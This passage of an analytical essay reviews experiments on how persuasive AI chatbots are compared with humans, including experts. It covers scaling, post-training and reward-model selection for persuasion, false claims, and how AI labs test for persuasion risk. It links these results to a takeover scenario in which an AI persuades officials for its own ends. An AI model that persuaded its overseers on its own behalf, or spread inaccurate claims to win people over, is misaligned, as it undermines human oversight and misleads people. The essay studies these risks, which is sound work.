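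A second experiment replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. Overall, participants complied with DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and with human persuaders 59.3% of the time on the same kinds of question, a difference that was not statistically significant. DeepSeek beat the humans only when arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker than the first experiment's because the human results came from that experiment, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two.

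Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and that these words went with higher compliance. But DeepSeek used them even more often and persuaded less, so confidence can't fully explain Claude's advantage. Claude also wrote about 70 words per chat, while the paid humans wrote about 14, barely enough to name an answer and give one reason for it. Money may have made the humans want to win, but they still wrote little, and I suspect someone with more time and practice at explaining things would have been a harder opponent.

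### Voters in three countries

People usually give up a quiz answer more readily than a preferred candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's candidate preferences during real campaigns. They randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. Another experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. The conversations lasted three to five rounds, and Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

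The AI shifted voters by about 2 to 4 points on a 0–100 scale in the United States and by about 10 points in Canada and Poland.

The most likely reason for the gap is that Americans had less left to learn. By the autumn of 2024 Donald Trump had been in the news almost daily for nine years, and most voters had already decided what they thought of him, so a chatbot's facts would seldom surprise them. The Massachusetts experiment fits this explanation, because Lin and colleagues found large effects among Americans on a subject many voters had probably thought little about. Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that party loyalty and choice of candidate tend to resist change, while opinions on less prominent policies are more flexible. But Canadians and Poles were choosing candidates too, so the type of decision can't explain the gap unless people also differed in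 how firmly they had made up their minds.

The AI was more persuasive when it offered facts and evidence about policy than when it discussed the candidates' personalities. In the conspiracy experiments, the model also relied on specific evidence. Some of the AI's claims were false, and in all three countries the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai, quoted by Nature Asia, warn that AI persuasion could spread errors unevenly even when operators instruct the model to be truthful, because it may have more information about one side than the other.

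The effects faded faster than in the conspiracy experiment. Roughly a third remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. One possible reason is that voters keep hearing the other side's arguments during a campaign, while few people try to restore someone's belief in a conspiracy theory.

Lin and colleagues report larger effects than those usually found for political video advertisements. This is impressive, but it compares a conversation with a short film, which a viewer can't question and can ignore. No human held the same conversations with these voters, so the experiment can't show how much a well-briefed campaign volunteer would have moved them.

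### The average of seven studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with people, selected from 112 papers. A meta-analysis puts the results of separate studies on a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The seven studies supplied 12 estimates from 17,422 participants. They include the studies by Bai, by Salvi and by Liu, and the studies of GPT-3's vaccination messages and propaganda. The search ended in May 2025, too early to include the voter experiments, and the conspiracy experiment did not qualify because it had no human persuader.

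They found practically no average difference between AI and humans. Hedges' g, the gap between two groups divided by how widely individual scores vary, averaged 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If people's scores on a 100-point scale typically spread about 25 points around their average, AI would be half a point ahead, with an interval from about one point behind humans to about two points ahead.

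But the studies disagreed far more than chance would produce. An estimated 76% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies, so asking what made some of them favour AI is more useful than averaging their results.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the language model used, the format (a conversation or a single message) or the topic explained the variation. None of these explained it alone, but a statistical model combining all three accounted for about 82% of it. In this combined analysis, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics. GPT-4 also did better than Claude.

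The advantage of conversation is plausible because a model can answer objections, but the evidence for it here is thin. The combined analysis estimates six quantities from 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be fitting noise. The studies also don't separate the three factors. The experiments with Claude were all conversations, while those with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 all used single messages. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its conversations were Salvi's political debates and its single messages were stories about health. In half of the results from those debates, GPT-4 had personal facts about its opponent, which may have helped it for reasons unrelated to conversation.

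Some of the results are also hard to believe. After adjustment for format and topic, the older GPT-3 models appear more persuasive than GPT-4. The published coefficients for Claude in a conversational quiz add up to about −0.07, a slight advantage for humans, but Liu and colleagues ran exactly that experiment and found Claude more persuasive. I would take the disagreement between studies seriously but treat this explanation of it as a guess.

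The average also combines models of different ages. Five of the 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An average near zero could easily result from older models being less persuasive than people and newer ones being more persuasive. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, the average favoured humans at first and rose to about zero as later studies were included. However, the later studies also used more live conversation, so the format may explain as much of the rise as the models do.

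## Can AI out-persuade experts?

Most of the human persuaders in the early experiments were survey participants with a few minutes to spare and no special talent for persuasion. Even those with money at stake in Liu's quiz wrote very little. A model that beat all of them could still lose to a professional persuader.

Two papers from 2025 compared models with experts, but neither tested them in live conversation with people who might be persuaded. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested political messages written by GPT-4 and by human persuasion experts on 4,955 people. GPT-4 rivalled the experts overall and beat them on some issues. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a program that won 85% of 20 simulated debates against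 cases written by people, as judged by another AI model. Five debate coaches also preferred the program's arguments to human ones, though a coach can prefer an argument without being persuaded by it.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran a much harder test. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 participants. They published the results in June 2026 and revised the paper in November. The original title stated that AI systems out-persuade expert humans, and the team fairly corrected it by adding "in text-based dialogue". They also changed the donation figures and added a follow-up survey.

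### Who argued for the humans

The least selected group were ordinary members of the public recruited through Prolific. A second group, also from Prolific, had advanced through a four-round online persuasion tournament, which the team preregistered separately. The elite debaters were more selected still, and the third experiment included 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

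The experts had time to prepare and a financial incentive to persuade. They could choose their issues and research them in advance, and the canvassers had the list of issues a week ahead. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and the best persuaders could win bonuses of £1,000. Before the first experiment, each debater held about five practice conversations with real participants, totaling about an hour and a half. The practice got them used to the chat window and the sort of people they would meet, but nobody told them how persuasive they had been.

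The rules of the chat also slowed the humans. The researchers blocked copying and pasting to stop debaters from using text from ChatGPT. Human persuaders also couldn't type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose every message on the spot. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed them compared with settings where they could paste in prepared answers. A real campaigner would probably keep a file of good answers to common objections.

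The AI side consisted of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told each model to persuade by supplying information, the strategy that had worked best in their 2025 study, so the AI also had some expert preparation. The first three experiments covered ten UK policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy, legalising assisted suicide, raising the state pension age and returning the Parthenon Marbles.

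### How far ahead the AI was

| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 8.2 |
| Winners of the online tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The AI shifted people by about 12.9 points relative to the control group. Subtracting its lead over each human group gives roughly 8 points for the debaters, 7 for the canvassers and just under 5 for the random members of the public. So the AI had more than one and a half times the effect of the best human group.

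The human groups finished close together. World-class debaters did less than four points better than people picked at random, and only one point better than the tournament winners. Canvassers who had had thousands of conversations did no better than the tournament winners. Expertise apparently helped only a little in this setting, so beating the experts is somewhat less impressive than it sounds.

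This may be because the experts had practised slightly different kinds of persuasion. Competitive debaters usually try to impress judges who are supposed to set aside their own opinions. The canvassers raise money for charities, and asking someone to sponsor a child is poor practice for arguing about the pension age. Both groups were still more persuasive than the public, so some of their skill carried over.

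In the first two experiments, participants were slightly more likely to drop out before the final questions if their partner was human, which could distort the comparison if those who left were unusually easy or hard to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the AI's lead in each experiment under unfavourable assumptions about who had left, and the AI remained ahead. They also found no sign that the human persuaders got worse as they tired.

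### Two attempts to close the gap

In the second experiment, the team gave elite debaters a coaching tool, but the AI that had beaten them before still beat them. The tool let debaters practise against the AI, look through their own past results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments in their conversations. It gave them their first feedback on how persuasive they were.

The team then tried slowing the AI down. In the first experiment, the debaters' messages had averaged about 51 words and taken about 92 seconds to arrive. A new version of the AI had to match both figures. Matching the delay was easy, but models are bad at writing to an exact length, and some kept overshooting while others undershot. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

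next target = (debaters' average − share collected × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

"Share collected" is the fraction of the planned conversations finished so far. Suppose that halfway through the experiment a model has averaged 61 words per message. Its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5, or 41 words. If it then averages 41 words in the second half, its overall average is 51. The method matches only the average length, so individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's.

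Coached debaters tied with this slower, terser AI. If the AI had been winning mainly by choosing better arguments, it should have kept more of its lead when it had to be brief. Apparently a good debater can choose arguments about as well as a frontier model, and the AI had been ahead mainly because it could type far more of them.

The researchers limited the AI's speed and the length of its replies at the same time, so the test doesn't show which mattered more. Participants who wait a minute and a half for each reply may lose interest, however long the reply is. The researchers could have separated the two effects by also testing an AI that replied instantly in 51 words, or one that replied slowly in several hundred.

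### Facts by the dozen

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it supplied more information. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted AI about 12.

Participants' ratings of their partner fit this explanation. When the AI had to be slow and brief, ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned each fell by nearly 12 points. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by about half as much. People also found the restricted AI more human.

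Across the groups of humans and models, average claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The team measured the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 claims to 20 should help about as much as going from 20 to 40.

The researchers also tested whether the AI's other qualities made it more persuasive. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found humans 0.9 points less persuasive than AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 points less to 1.1 points more. When they included the restricted AI, they found humans 1.4 points more persuasive. Neither difference was statistically significant, so a human and an AI that made the same number of claims would be expected to be about equally persuasive.

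This is good evidence that the facts caused the persuasion, but not proof. The 89% figure comes from group averages, which usually correlate much more strongly than results from individual conversations, and there were only a few human groups. The number of claims also wasn't randomly assigned within each group. A curious participant asks more questions and gets more facts in reply, and her curiosity may also make her easier to persuade. Restricting the AI avoids this problem, but it reduced explanations, examples and polite remarks along with the facts.

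Another experiment complicates the explanation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, told four models to use information, an instruction that had worked in the 2025 UK study. In their first experiment, with 12,988 participants, the instruction made no clear difference overall, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. These points are on a different measure, the percentage of people who support the position being argued for. Perhaps newer models already offer plenty of facts without the instruction, so it had little to add, but that would not explain why it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

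Claim density also measures only the number of claims, not whether they are relevant or true. In the 2026 study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate. An AI that out-persuades a human by making 37 claims in 15 minutes also gives its listener very little time to check any of them.

### A pound for Save the Children

The fourth experiment gave the professionals a better chance. Their firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The researchers told Claude to focus on concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

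People who talked to Claude gave 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus, or nearly 15 pence, than people who talked to a canvasser. The June version reported a smaller lead of 10.8 points. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude increased donations by more than three times as much as the canvassers did. In the June figures, the canvassers raised only about six pence more per person than the neutral conversation, with a confidence interval that started at zero.

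The canvassers raised only six pence more than small talk did, which suggests that they were far from their best in a chat window. AppcoUK's real donors gave an average of about £36.50 each, presumably in person, and the canvassers probably lost much of what makes them good at their job when they had to type. The experiment shows that Claude is better than they are at raising money by typing, which is still useful for a charity to know.

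According to the June version, participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques the researchers asked about, including some that Claude had no instructions to use, such as getting people to plan when and how they will give. Claude may be better at all of them, but people who enjoyed a conversation may also give it high marks on every question, in which case the ratings are weak evidence of which technique worked.

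The donation result also doesn't follow directly from the claim-density explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. They chose facts about the impact of a donation because that kind of information had led people to act before. So the kind of facts people are given, as well as the number, seems to affect what they do.

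### Most of the effect fades

In September 2026 the team invited all the participants back, a median of ten months after their conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the third. The AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially.

Participants from the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first. The researchers found no lasting effect on how much of the new bonus participants gave to Save the Children. This matters less to a charity that asks for money once than to one that hopes for monthly donations.

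The follow-up was not preregistered, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who ignore it. But the fading is so large that neither problem seems likely to explain it.

Earlier studies, which covered shorter periods, had found that effects faded more slowly. David Rand, a senior author of two papers published in December 2025, said in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about half the effect remained after a month in Britain. If a 12.9-point effect kept halving every month, 0.4 points would be left after five months and almost nothing after ten. Since 1.9 points remained, most of the change may disappear quickly while a small part lasts much longer. This is a guess, because the studies used different issues and models.

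An AI could talk to the same person more than once. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that future work test repeated conversation, and one experiment has tried a version of it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) assigned some of 3,160 participants to a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved them by 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 21 points. Repetition evidently doesn't guarantee that small effects add up, although the subject may not have come up very often.

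### A chatbot against a video

A Dutch news report of July 2026, Metronieuws' *Onderzoek*, appears to contradict all this. It says researchers at Cambridge University found that chatbots and a video of a human were equally persuasive about immigration. The experiment is real, but the researchers were at Yale. Their paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues, later appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Cambridge University Press publishes that journal, which probably explains the mistake.

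*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, researchers randomly assigned 5,150 people to four groups. One group watched a video unrelated to immigration, and another watched a three-minute video of a teacher giving personal reasons for supporting a more welcoming immigration policy. The other two groups chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which posed as a human in one group and said it was an AI in the other. The teacher and the chatbots all changed people's attitudes, and the researchers found no difference between them, either immediately or five weeks later. The second experiment, on three issues, found either no consistent difference or a slight advantage for the human videos.

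This result conflicts less with the UK study than the headlines suggest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is older than any Claude model in the UK experiments. The human opponent was also recorded, so they couldn't answer questions but could use their face, their voice and a personal story. The UK canvassers could tell a personal story only by typing it, without a face or voice.

Three of the Yale researchers later repeated the comparison with newer models. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues tested four of these models against a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower rate that state colleges charge residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points. All four chatbots raised it by more, with an average of 20.3 points.

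The researchers had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault meant participants saw a blank page instead of the video. They instead used the human result from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjusted result was 5.9 points for the human advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The immigration result is more trustworthy because a computer assigned people to the video or a chatbot within the same experiment.

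Newer models could plausibly explain why the AI went from tying to winning, but the contest was also less equal than before. A typical chatbot wrote 614 words. That would take around four minutes to say at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, several times the length of the advertisement. As in the UK study, the AI may have won partly by saying more.

### What the contest left out

If the AI's advantage comes largely from how much it can write, speech should reduce that advantage. A debater took 92 seconds to send 51 words, but somebody talking at 150 words a minute would say about 230 in that time. An AI speaking aloud couldn't go much faster without becoming hard to follow, though it might still fit more facts into each minute and would never lose track of its argument.

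In *AI 2027*, officials talk to Agent-5 over video, so it would lose some of the advantage that let AI win the typed contests, although it would have hours with each official every day instead of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues are cautious about predicting how speech would change their results. People might be more persuasive face to face, where listeners can judge their standing and sincerity, but the team cites recent research that found political messages only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

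All the persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers warn that the AI may not have the same advantage over human persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A minister, for example, may accept a longtime colleague's weak argument over a stranger's strong one. In the October vote of *AI 2027*, executives the committee knows make the case for continuing, and an unfamiliar AI might have done worse. By December, though, Agent-5 is more familiar than an outside expert who warns against it.

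The AI and the human persuaders faced the same paid participants and the same low stakes, so these conditions gave the AI no obvious advantage. But they make the size of the effect a poor guide to how well either would persuade an official who risks her career on the answer.

### Which kind of superhuman?

In typed conversations about policy, current AI models are more persuasive than ordinary members of the public, and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

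AIs have also beaten experts, but only certain kinds. Tadepalli summarises the UK study as showing that the best AIs out-persuade "the best humans we can find". The humans were among the best debaters, but the researchers didn't recruit experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople, who have spent years changing the minds of people with something to lose. Coached debaters also tied with the restricted AI, which suggests that the AI won mostly through speed and volume. This still counts as being better at persuasion, since a real AI doesn't have to wait 92 seconds before replying, but it is different from understanding people more deeply.

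No AI in these experiments came close to being able to convince almost anyone of almost anything. People moved an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale, and most of that effect was gone within months. *AI 2027* doesn't require unlimited persuasion, though. It treats a lobbyist's skill as enough, and a model that beats elite debaters in typed conversation may already have some of that skill. But much of a lobbyist's work is knowing whom to approach and when, and keeping their trust for years, which a 14-minute chat with a stranger can't test.

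## Do more capable models persuade better?

AI companies keep releasing models more capable than the ones that beat the debaters. If persuasion improved as quickly as programming or mathematics, an average shift of 13 points might soon look small. The experiments so far suggest that persuasion is improving more slowly, and that a model's size matters less than what its developer does after the initial training.

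Researchers usually measure how many percentage points more persuasive models become when their size or training compute increases tenfold. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Making a model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text therefore takes a hundred times the compute.

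Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters shifts people's views by 5 points, and each tenfold increase in parameters adds 2 points. A model with 10 billion parameters would then shift them by 7 points, and one with 100 billion by 9. Both increases add 2 points, but the first requires 9 billion extra parameters and the second requires 90 billion.

### Single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 25,982 American adults in April and May 2024. People in the AI group each read one message of 150 to 250 words about one of ten policy issues. The smallest model had 70 million parameters. The largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret, so the team assumed 300 billion parameters for each. The team gave all the open models the same post-training to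 separate its effect from that of size.

A message from a model of average size moved people by 5.8 points. The published slope is about 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, but much of the gain came among the small models. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. The best-fitting curve flattens out among the largest models. It predicts that a model ten times larger than the assumed 300 billion parameters would move people less than one point further, and a model a hundred times larger only 1.25 points further.

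The team also scored each model on whether its messages were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side. Models that scored 2 or less out of 3 were not persuasive at all. Larger models may therefore persuade better partly because they are better at writing a coherent paragraph on the right topic. The biggest models already had full marks and could not improve further on this measure, which would explain the flattening, though this analysis was exploratory.

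Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* had reported a more impressive trend in April 2024. It compared three generations of Claude on 28 subjects that people had probably not thought much about, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words and rated the claim again. Among both the small and the large models, each generation was more persuasive than the one before. Claude 3 Opus's arguments were about as persuasive as those written by people who were not experts.

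These results are compatible. Each new generation of Claude differs from the last in size, data and post-training, so Anthropic's comparison shows that its models were getting more persuasive, but not why. Most readers also moved no more than one step on the scale.

### Nineteen models

The *Science* study that supplied the AI's strategy against the debaters is the best attempt to separate these causes. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 British political issues.

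News reports give two different participant counts, both from the paper. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) gives nearly 77,000, while Simon gives more than 42,000. The three experiments had 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants, a total of 76,977. Many people joined more than one experiment, so the number of different people was 42,357.

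Conversations persuaded people much more than single messages did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted people's views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by another 2.9. For GPT-4.5, a message shifted views by 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.6. The diminishing returns to capability seen with single messages may therefore not apply to chatbots, which can use their extra ability to answer objections.

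The table shows what each change to the AI added to its average effect.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Training on conversations that had persuaded people | 0.3 (not significant) |
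| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The estimate for compute has a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.1 points, and it rises slightly, to 1.8, among open models given identical post-training. Among models that companies post-trained in their own ways, the gain was only 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Differences in post-training may be hiding a benefit from size in these models. Grok-3, for example, used an estimated twelve times as much compute as GPT-4o but shifted people by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

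That version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, but the update to a chatbot that millions of people already used apparently increased its persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in compute would have.

### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They began by training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this barely helped. Perhaps what persuaded one person about rail fares does little to persuade another person about a different subject.

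Their second method used a reward model, a separate AI trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. With the reward model, the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, rose from about 6 points to 9, matching or beating the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

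Hackenburg told the University of Oxford that fine-tuning can make "very small, widely-available models" as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. But fine-tuning the small model on persuasive conversations gave it no significant advantage. The improvement came from using a reward model to choose each reply, and that reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's service. A propagandist with a laptop would need a similar reward model and tens of thousands of conversations to train it on. A well-funded campaign could probably afford this, and might get by with an open reward model, but the experiment didn't test one.

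The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding 0.6 points to an average of 9.8. The researchers suspect that these models write such similar replies each time that choosing between them makes little difference. They also note that the reward model chose only between replies to the same instruction, so the method might work better if it could also choose between strategies.

### Facts beat psychology

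In every persuasive conversation, the AI received one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was to be as persuasive as it could. Others came from research on how people persuade each other. Moral reframing, for instance, ties a policy to values the listener already holds, so a patriot might hear that wind farms make Britain less dependent on foreign gas. Deep canvassing means asking people about their views and listening at length before arguing.

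The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than no strategy. The poor results for these psychological techniques may apply only to machines. People may not be moved by a chatbot's patience because it takes no effort, whereas a human canvasser gives up an evening to listen.

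Across the eight instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The same pattern appeared in 2026, when claim density seemed to explain most of the AI's lead over the debaters.

### Does it help to know the listener?

The researchers tested three ways of personalising the AI's arguments, which added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Political consultants call this microtargeting, and Cambridge Analytica, a firm that worked with Facebook data, made it notorious after the 2016 US election. Many people fear that AI will study each voter and find the argument that works on that person alone. In the simplest version tested, the AI saw the participant's starting opinion and their reasons for it. The other two added details such as age, party and trust in AI, and used them to train the chatbot or the reward model.

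Earlier, smaller experiments had similar results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 facts about each reader to use in its messages. Its tailored messages were persuasive, but not detectably more so than its generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear benefit from tailoring.

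The exception is Salvi's debate experiment, where GPT-4 had a clear advantage over humans only when it knew a few personal facts about its opponent. It was much smaller and less precise, so the *Science* study is the better guide to the average effect. Personal knowledge may also help more in a debate than in ordinary conversation.

A small gain from personalization makes sense if people respond to arguments in broadly similar ways. A good reason to build a railway usually appeals to both a teacher and a plumber, so an AI that already has the best general argument gains little from information about the person. But all these experiments gave the AI only about as much information as a questionnaire collects. An assistant that has read a minister's email for a year could use what she has promised and whom she fears, and nobody has measured how much more persuasive that would make it.

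### More facts, more mistakes

An AI that persuades by making factual claims may make false ones. The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample, its scores agreed well with professional fact-checkers' scores. The team counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. This standard is fairly generous, since a claim that scores 55 may still be misleading.

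Most of the changes that made the AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Its newer post-training also lowered accuracy, by about 12.5 percentage points relative to the August version. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. Training on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by nearly 5 points but didn't make the models noticeably more persuasive.

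The evidence is mostly against the idea that the false claims themselves persuade people. When researchers told one large Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, a little less persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims. Someone who has to produce 25 facts about bus lanes in nine minutes will probably start with the ones they are sure of and guess later.

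Anthropic's earlier experiment is the main evidence on the other side. Claude was most persuasive overall when its instructions let it invent facts and sources. Invention may help more in a single message, which the reader can't question, or on unfamiliar subjects like the ones Anthropic chose.

The researchers then estimated what an AI could do with the best combination of model, instruction, personalisation and post-training. They used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive and checked how far those participants had moved. The average shift was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, nearly seven of them inaccurate (30%), compared with 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16%), in the typical conversation.

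Among the open models with identical post-training, larger ones were more accurate. But in one experiment, GPT-4.5 got more than 30% of its claims wrong, about as many as a small Llama and more than the much older GPT-3.5. Rewarding a model for sounding convincing can evidently undo some of the accuracy gained by making it bigger, although nobody outside OpenAI can say whether this happened to GPT-4.5.

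### Two more tenfold increases

The published slopes allow a rough forecast. Leading models shifted people by about 10.6 points in the *Science* study, and the table estimates the shift after one and two further tenfold increases in compute. Hackenburg and colleagues published the forecast in the first row. The other two rows apply the same calculation to their separate slopes.

| Slope taken from | Gain per tenfold | Ten times the compute | A hundred times the compute |
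|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 12.4 | 14.3 |
| Companies' own post-trained models | 0.32 | 10.9 | 11.2 |

These effects are all far from mind control. Even with a hundred times the compute, the average listener who starts at 40 would end up near 54, and a friend could still persuade them otherwise the next day. The forecast gain is also smaller than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o.

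The straight line may overstate how much more persuasive models become with more compute. Its slope depends heavily on small models, and the third row, which covers the models people actually use, is compatible with no gain at all. The gains flattened for single messages and might later do the same for conversations, though a curve fitted to the conversation results predicted them no better than the line did. There may also be limits to how far people can be persuaded, regardless of compute.

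But the line could also be too low, because it only accounts for compute. Developers also improve models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before they answer, and better post-training has already added more than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. Nine-minute chats may also fail to show other improvements, such as the ability to plan a campaign over six months.

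The newer models of 2026 moved people by 12.9 points, which falls between the two forecasts in the first row. This supports the forecasts less than it seems to, because the debaters had chosen the issues, the conversations were longer, and the six models included GPT-4o as well as its successors.

### What the companies test

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, listed four risks to track: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI graded each from low to critical. For persuasion, medium meant matching typical human writing, high meant matching a well-resourced campaign that could change opinion across a country, and critical meant being able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The top two grades resemble the second and third meanings of superhuman persuasion.

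One of OpenAI's tests used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. OpenAI had its models reply to these posts and asked people to rate the replies alongside human ones. In 2024 it placed GPT-4o and its first reasoning models at around the 80th to 90th percentile of the human writers, meaning that a randomly chosen reply by one of these models had roughly an 80 to 90 per cent chance of rating higher than a randomly chosen human reply. The human writers argue for fun, so they are a stronger comparison group than random survey participants. But the raters were judging arguments about somebody else's opinion, so the test didn't measure whether the replies changed the raters' own views.

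In 2024 Anthropic tried using its models to rate how persuasive arguments were, which would save companies a lot of money if it worked. The models' scores matched human judgements poorly, perhaps because the models favoured their own arguments or agreed too readily with whatever they read.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risks to test for. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer test for it specifically, although its recent models had been rated medium risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new risks of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its criteria and needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, backed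 by safeguards and investigations of misuse.

That argument is reasonable for a chatbot that moves people by ten points for a few weeks, but less so for the scenario in *AI 2027*, where the danger comes from an AI that persuades people on its own behalf. A ban on what customers may do doesn't address that danger.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the removal of persuasion the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had thought its inclusion was one of the best things about the first version, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained instead that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. That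 change also matters for persuasion, because post-training can make a model much more persuasive without making it bigger. The more persuasive version of GPT-4o had come out less than three weeks before OpenAI changed its framework.

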